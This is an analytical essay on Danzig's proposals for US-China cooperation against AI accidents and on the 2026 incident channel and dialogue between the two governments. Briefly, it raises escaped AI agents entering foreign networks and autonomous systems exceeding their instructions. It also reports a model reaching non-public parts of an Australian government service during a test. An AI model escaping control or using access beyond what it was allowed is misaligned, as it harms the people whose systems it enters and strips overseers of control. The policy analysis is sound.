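AI looks like a poor candidate on all three counts. Both governments see it as a source of relative advantage, a lead may last only months, and software is easy to hide. Some of Danzig's instruments still fit these conditions much better than others. A promise to report an escaped AI agent gives neither side a better model and remains useful however long the race lasts. If the agent reaches foreign computers, its victims may expose a failure to report it. A treaty limiting what each side may build would meet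 none of the conditions. Three cases from the early Cold War are weak evidence for predictions about AI, but they suggest starting with reports and contingency plans.

Modest results may also be enough for Danzig, who wants fewer accidents and better handling of them. Neither goal requires a change in which rival is ahead.

### Three objections

Critics can object that helping a rival with safety makes it stronger, and RAND gives examples of how this could happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it Communist Party ideology as readily as liberal values. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of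 chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive information that could leak to the other side.

Safety improvements can also encourage people to take more risks. American officials withheld permissive action links from Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness once it felt more in control of them. Similarly, making AI somewhat safer might lead the Chinese military to use it where it is still unreliable. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of risk compensation supports this concern.

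RAND sees some truth in the argument that Chinese researchers will discover the same techniques anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter. Its better answer is to choose subjects carefully, since the two countries can discuss incident reporting, risk management and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous without revealing how to build one. The United States might also learn from China, whose three AI regulations in force in early 2025 all required some form of incident reporting.

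Some of Danzig's instruments are much safer to offer rivals than others. Reporting and contingency plans reveal relatively little technology, while shared controls may require handing some over. An off switch for AI agents might be worth sharing if it could only shut them down, but a general method for making agents obedient would also make them more useful in war.

The second objection is that nobody can verify promises about software. Klare accepts that AI and cyber operations are harder to count and monitor than missiles, but quotes the nuclear policy scholar James Acton in reply. Acton argues that a pledge by the nuclear powers not to hack each other's nuclear command systems would not be verifiable in the traditional sense, but would still be "enforceable" because each state could detect an intrusion and retaliate.

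Watching for intrusions works reasonably well for checking a promise not to attack, though a good intruder may stay hidden for a long time, but it works badly for checking a promise to be careful. If China agreed to test its military AI thoroughly and then skipped half the tests, there would be no intrusion for Americans to detect, and they might learn of the breach only from the resulting accident. Closer inspection would help, but McDonnell warns that verification can become a form of intelligence collection that gives one side an advantage. He recommends making it only as invasive as needed to catch cheating in time. That balance may be hard to find for AI, because an inspector who can tell how well a model has been tested has probably learned a lot about the model.

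A third worry is that a rival will use talks to slow the United States down or to spy on it. There are some grounds for this, since the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961 with a large series that it must have spent months preparing while the moratorium still held. A rival could similarly prepare to break an agreement to pause AI development, but an agreement to report accidents doesn't carry this risk because it wouldn't require anyone to stop working.

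Both sides can learn from talks, which answers the objection about spying. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former senior US officials favored a dialogue even for its own sake. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without talks, she argued, Washington would cut itself off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it."

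Chu's argument may win over skeptics in Washington, but Danzig supports talks for a different reason. He wants the two sides to understand the risks of a mistake together. A Chinese official who reads that Americans hope to find and exploit weaknesses will have less reason to describe an accident frankly. Both governments know that some intelligence gathering is unavoidable whenever rivals meet, but advertising it as the purpose is likely to produce worse information about accidents.

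### Danzig's call for speed in 2025

Danzig returned to AI with a very different emphasis in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*, which RAND published in 2025. He told ChinaTalk that July that AI automates both the defense of software and attacks on it, so whoever develops these capabilities first has an advantage that is "significant but perishable." A country could repair its own systems before others were ready to attack them. It could also deter opponents from attacking by planting exploits (hidden ways in) in their software. He expects rivals to follow quickly but thinks even a brief lead can be critical to a country that knows how to use it.

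Danzig told ChinaTalk that he still counts accidents, as well as malevolence, among the human risks of AI. He also said that competitors are probably good for humanity in the long term because they place some limits on American power, though he would not like them to prevail. But he proposed domestic remedies rather than talks with China. He called for more expertise in government, closer ties with AI companies and more attention to cyber operations at the Pentagon.

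The defensive half of this program fits the 2018 report well. Malicious software that spreads by accident uses the same kinds of flaws as a deliberate attack, so repairing them quickly protects Americans from both without taking anything away from China.

Planting exploits in a rival's systems is hard to reconcile with helping that rival keep control of them. If Chinese engineers found American code in their power grid when the power failed, they could easily conclude that the United States had caused the blackout, even if the cause was a fault of their own. The American code might also malfunction and cause an accident itself. And a government that reports its software failures honestly shows its rival where to look for vulnerabilities to exploit.

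Danzig could answer that the United States and the Soviet Union also combined threats with cooperation during the Cold War, aiming thousands of warheads at each other while running a hotline and sharing ways to prevent unauthorized launches. Acton's argument even suggests that the ability to retaliate through software could help enforce a pledge. This is a fair defense of deterrence in general, but unlike a missile in Montana, a hidden exploit may sit inside the adversary's command system, where it could be mistaken for the start of an attack.

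The two positions are therefore compatible in principle but hard to combine. McDonnell's conditions show why, since cooperation between rivals tends to fail when a country has a short time horizon and cares very much about relative gains, as it does when hurrying to use a perishable advantage. RAND's *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), published a few months after Danzig's paper, recommends seeking agreements to limit cyber competition and says that public accords and private understandings can change Chinese behavior. Such limits could leave room for much of what Danzig wants. The United States could repair its own software as fast as possible and still agree with China that both will keep their exploits out of nuclear command systems, where a mistake would be hardest to survive.

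## Accident risk in US-China talks on AI

American and Chinese experts began discussing the risks of AI with each other in 2014, four years before Danzig's report, according to CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022). Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The two governments held official talks in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The channel resembles the reporting system Danzig recommended, but there is no known link between his report and the talks.

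### Others who reached the same conclusion

The CNAS commentary, written for Foreign Policy in April 2022, calls for both countries to reduce the threat from AI accidents, and its reasoning resembles Danzig's. Machine-learning systems break easily even in good conditions. Poor information and high pressure in a military crisis make accidents more likely and more serious. A weapon on high alert might mistake a routine event for an attack and respond automatically. In 2022, nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision, but some ships' defenses did not.

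The commentary also describes distrust that could undermine Danzig's proposals. Retired Chinese military leaders told its author that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI were a bad-faith attempt to avoid negotiations on restricting autonomous weapons. American observers were equally skeptical of China, which wanted to ban only autonomous weapons that both kill indiscriminately and cannot be recalled. Each side suspected the other of talking about safety to protect its own weapons. An American offer to help China prevent accidents would probably meet the same suspicion.

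CNAS also published Danzig's report, but that does not show that he influenced the commentary. His influence is easier to find in research on competition. *The Manhattan Trap* and Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed* both cite him, but to analyze the dangers of a race rather than to plan talks.

In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published proposals for telling an accident from an attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether anyone had ordered the attack.

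Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. Being able to say that an operation is under investigation may be the most useful, because the government often won't know the cause yet. Neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the two experts' proposals by mid-September.

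### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China had already raised similar concerns in a 2021 position paper on military AI, where it warned of "strategic miscalculation" and the "escalation of conflicts" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). These concerns are broader than accidents, but an AI malfunction could lead to either.

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after the two governments had recognized a need for them. The outcomes were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). One reason may have been that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch.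 Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the only concrete understanding on AI that the US and China reached before the new talks was Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

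Official contact resumed only in 2026. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The talks left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

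China's Commerce Ministry described the New York discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side. Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, which should help get decisions made. But neither man's department runs a military or tests AI models, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt talks that depend on trade negotiators.

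Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The forum is called the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue in the American text and the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in the Chinese text. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for all AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November." The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

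In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

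Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's security risks. Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue met in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders' conversation may have replaced it, but an hour-long summit that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran could hardly have settled how an alert system should work.

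### What the incident channel would do

If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could reasonably suspect the US government. A prompt alert would give them another explanation. As Bessent describes the channel, either government could use it to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own country's models.

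The governments have not said publicly which incidents count, who will staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the first gap the day after the summit, and EconoTimes found that all three remained in mid-November.

The threshold for reporting incidents is difficult to set. Many warnings will come too late if only incidents that have already caused damage count, but counting every escape from a test will force companies to reveal many embarrassing failures to a rival government, and officials may stop paying attention to the alerts. EconoTimes describes a case that would be hard to classify under any definition, in which OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise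 in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to report the incident if the service had been Chinese. A channel between Washington and Beijing would also not have warned Australia.

Staffing matters because earlier lines to Beijing have failed. Lim and Kok recall that when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Danzig wants reporting systems for situations like this, in which a government has caused an accident and wants to explain itself. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has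 agreed on a response, which may take days or longer.

A written alert could avoid part of this problem, because the person receiving it would need permission only to pass it on, not to negotiate. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, examines one such model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The American and Russian centers operate around the clock and exchange short messages in a fixed format. They mostly handle notifications under arms control agreements, so their staff get regular practice. An AI channel that carried only emergency messages might go unused for a year and then fail when needed.

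Al-Sayed's main objection to copying the nuclear centers is that governments know what their own missiles are doing, but private companies hold most of the information about advanced AI. American companies voluntarily give the government their models for testing, and some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. She therefore considers the channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable. That seems too strong, because a voluntary report is still worth passing on, but the channel cannot be faster or more complete than the reports that reach Washington. This gap in government knowledge may be smaller in China, where AI regulations already required some incident reporting in early 2025.

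The lack of an agreed response may matter most in a fast-moving incident. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria and a shared understanding of how to respond, either side could still misread a technical event as an attack. The contingency plans Danzig recommends would settle the criteria and responses in advance, but the two governments have not announced any such plans.

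### Confidence-building, not arms control

Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between the two, and they have no provisions for enforcement or verification.

She is clearly right about the category, and the same limits help explain why two governments that distrust each other could agree so quickly, since neither had to give anything up. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notification system requires only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thought such a measure was easy to achieve, but he doubted that the two sides would use it effectively and expected little change in their competition.

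The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, is a precedent for keeping modest contacts going. Godek and Elmgren draw on it in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* to propose a standing dialogue on AI. They conclude that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. The incident channel is narrow enough, but the uncertainty over the November exchange is a poor start toward regular meetings.

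A narrow scope may also be all that the two countries can achieve. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a poll that asked veterans of official US-China dialogues and experts in unofficial AI safety talks to rate 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation would generally be valuable, but the veterans saw a better-than-even chance of productive official talks on only two topics, one of them nuclear risk. The poll reflects only informed opinion, though the respondents have seen many such talks fail.

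### How the results compare with Danzig's proposals

Danzig wanted rivals to use five instruments. By early December 2026, the United States and China had begun on two of them.

| Danzig's instrument | What the two governments have announced |
|---|---|
| Agreed reporting systems | Begun: an incident channel, with no public rules for using it |
| Shared controls | Absent: Bessent expects exchanges on testing, but no common safeguards |
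| Common contingency plans | Absent: nothing public on what follows an alert |
| Norms | Begun: human control over nuclear use, and reportedly over major military action |
| Treaties | Absent |

The exchanges on testing could eventually lead to shared controls, but so far the talks have dealt much more with what happens after something goes wrong than with how to prevent it.

The newest norm depends on Bessent's account. After returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same answer, he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." The second version is much narrower, since it would apparently let a machine make minor decisions alone. In the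 Chinese account, which is vaguer still, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

Jiang had warned about this in September, urging the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Without a shared definition, an officer's approval of a list of 50 targets in a minute might count as human involvement in one country but not in the other.

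Even a precise rule would not reassure Danzig much, because he thinks a human in the loop is a weak safeguard when the human depends on machines for information. Slovic and Lin (2026) support this view in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warning that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a nuclear crisis, accelerate escalation and amplify human blind spots. The rule would at least forbid a machine to launch a major attack on its own. That is worth having if both militaries obey it, but neither can easily check whether the other does.

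The talks also leave out much of what worried Danzig. Russia, the other major nuclear rival of the United States, has no part in them or in the incident channel. Coverage linked in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi have met Vladimir Putin for a three-way summit that ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that Russia will join the AI arrangements.

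The omission of biotechnology is more serious. A pathogen release is the clearest case of an accident that can spread from one country to the rest of the world, yet a channel for AI incidents would not cover an ordinary laboratory leak. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that physical security at biological laboratories has to improve worldwide, and hopes that US-China talks on AI can lay the foundation. They may in time, but so far they concern only AI.

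### Reservations in Washington and Beijing

Each government tends to see the other as the main problem. Trump has said that regulating AI would help China and that whichever nation leads in AI "wins," according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). His administration has criticized proposals for "globalist governance," as Al-Sayed notes. Even when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. On September 8, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

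Beijing suspects that American concern about safety is partly a way to hold China back. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." Amodei's proposals are consistent from an American point of view, since he fears both accidents and a Chinese lead, but a Chinese official could fairly object that the chip limits apply only to China.

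The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China is willing to continue the dialogue with Washington but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further and proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards," according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump's opposition to global rules makes such a discussion unlikely soon. A bilateral alert line is one of the few measures that fit both positions, because it commits neither country to a wider system.

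Chip restrictions may strain the talks more than any disagreement about safety. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent afterward defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. In Stafford and colleagues' model, keeping a rival slightly behind can lead it to gamble. The restrictions also give Beijing reason to treat an American request for information about Chinese AI failures as an attempt to measure how far behind China is.

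Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will have to divide their attention there among the rules for the incident channel, unfinished tariff cuts, and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.
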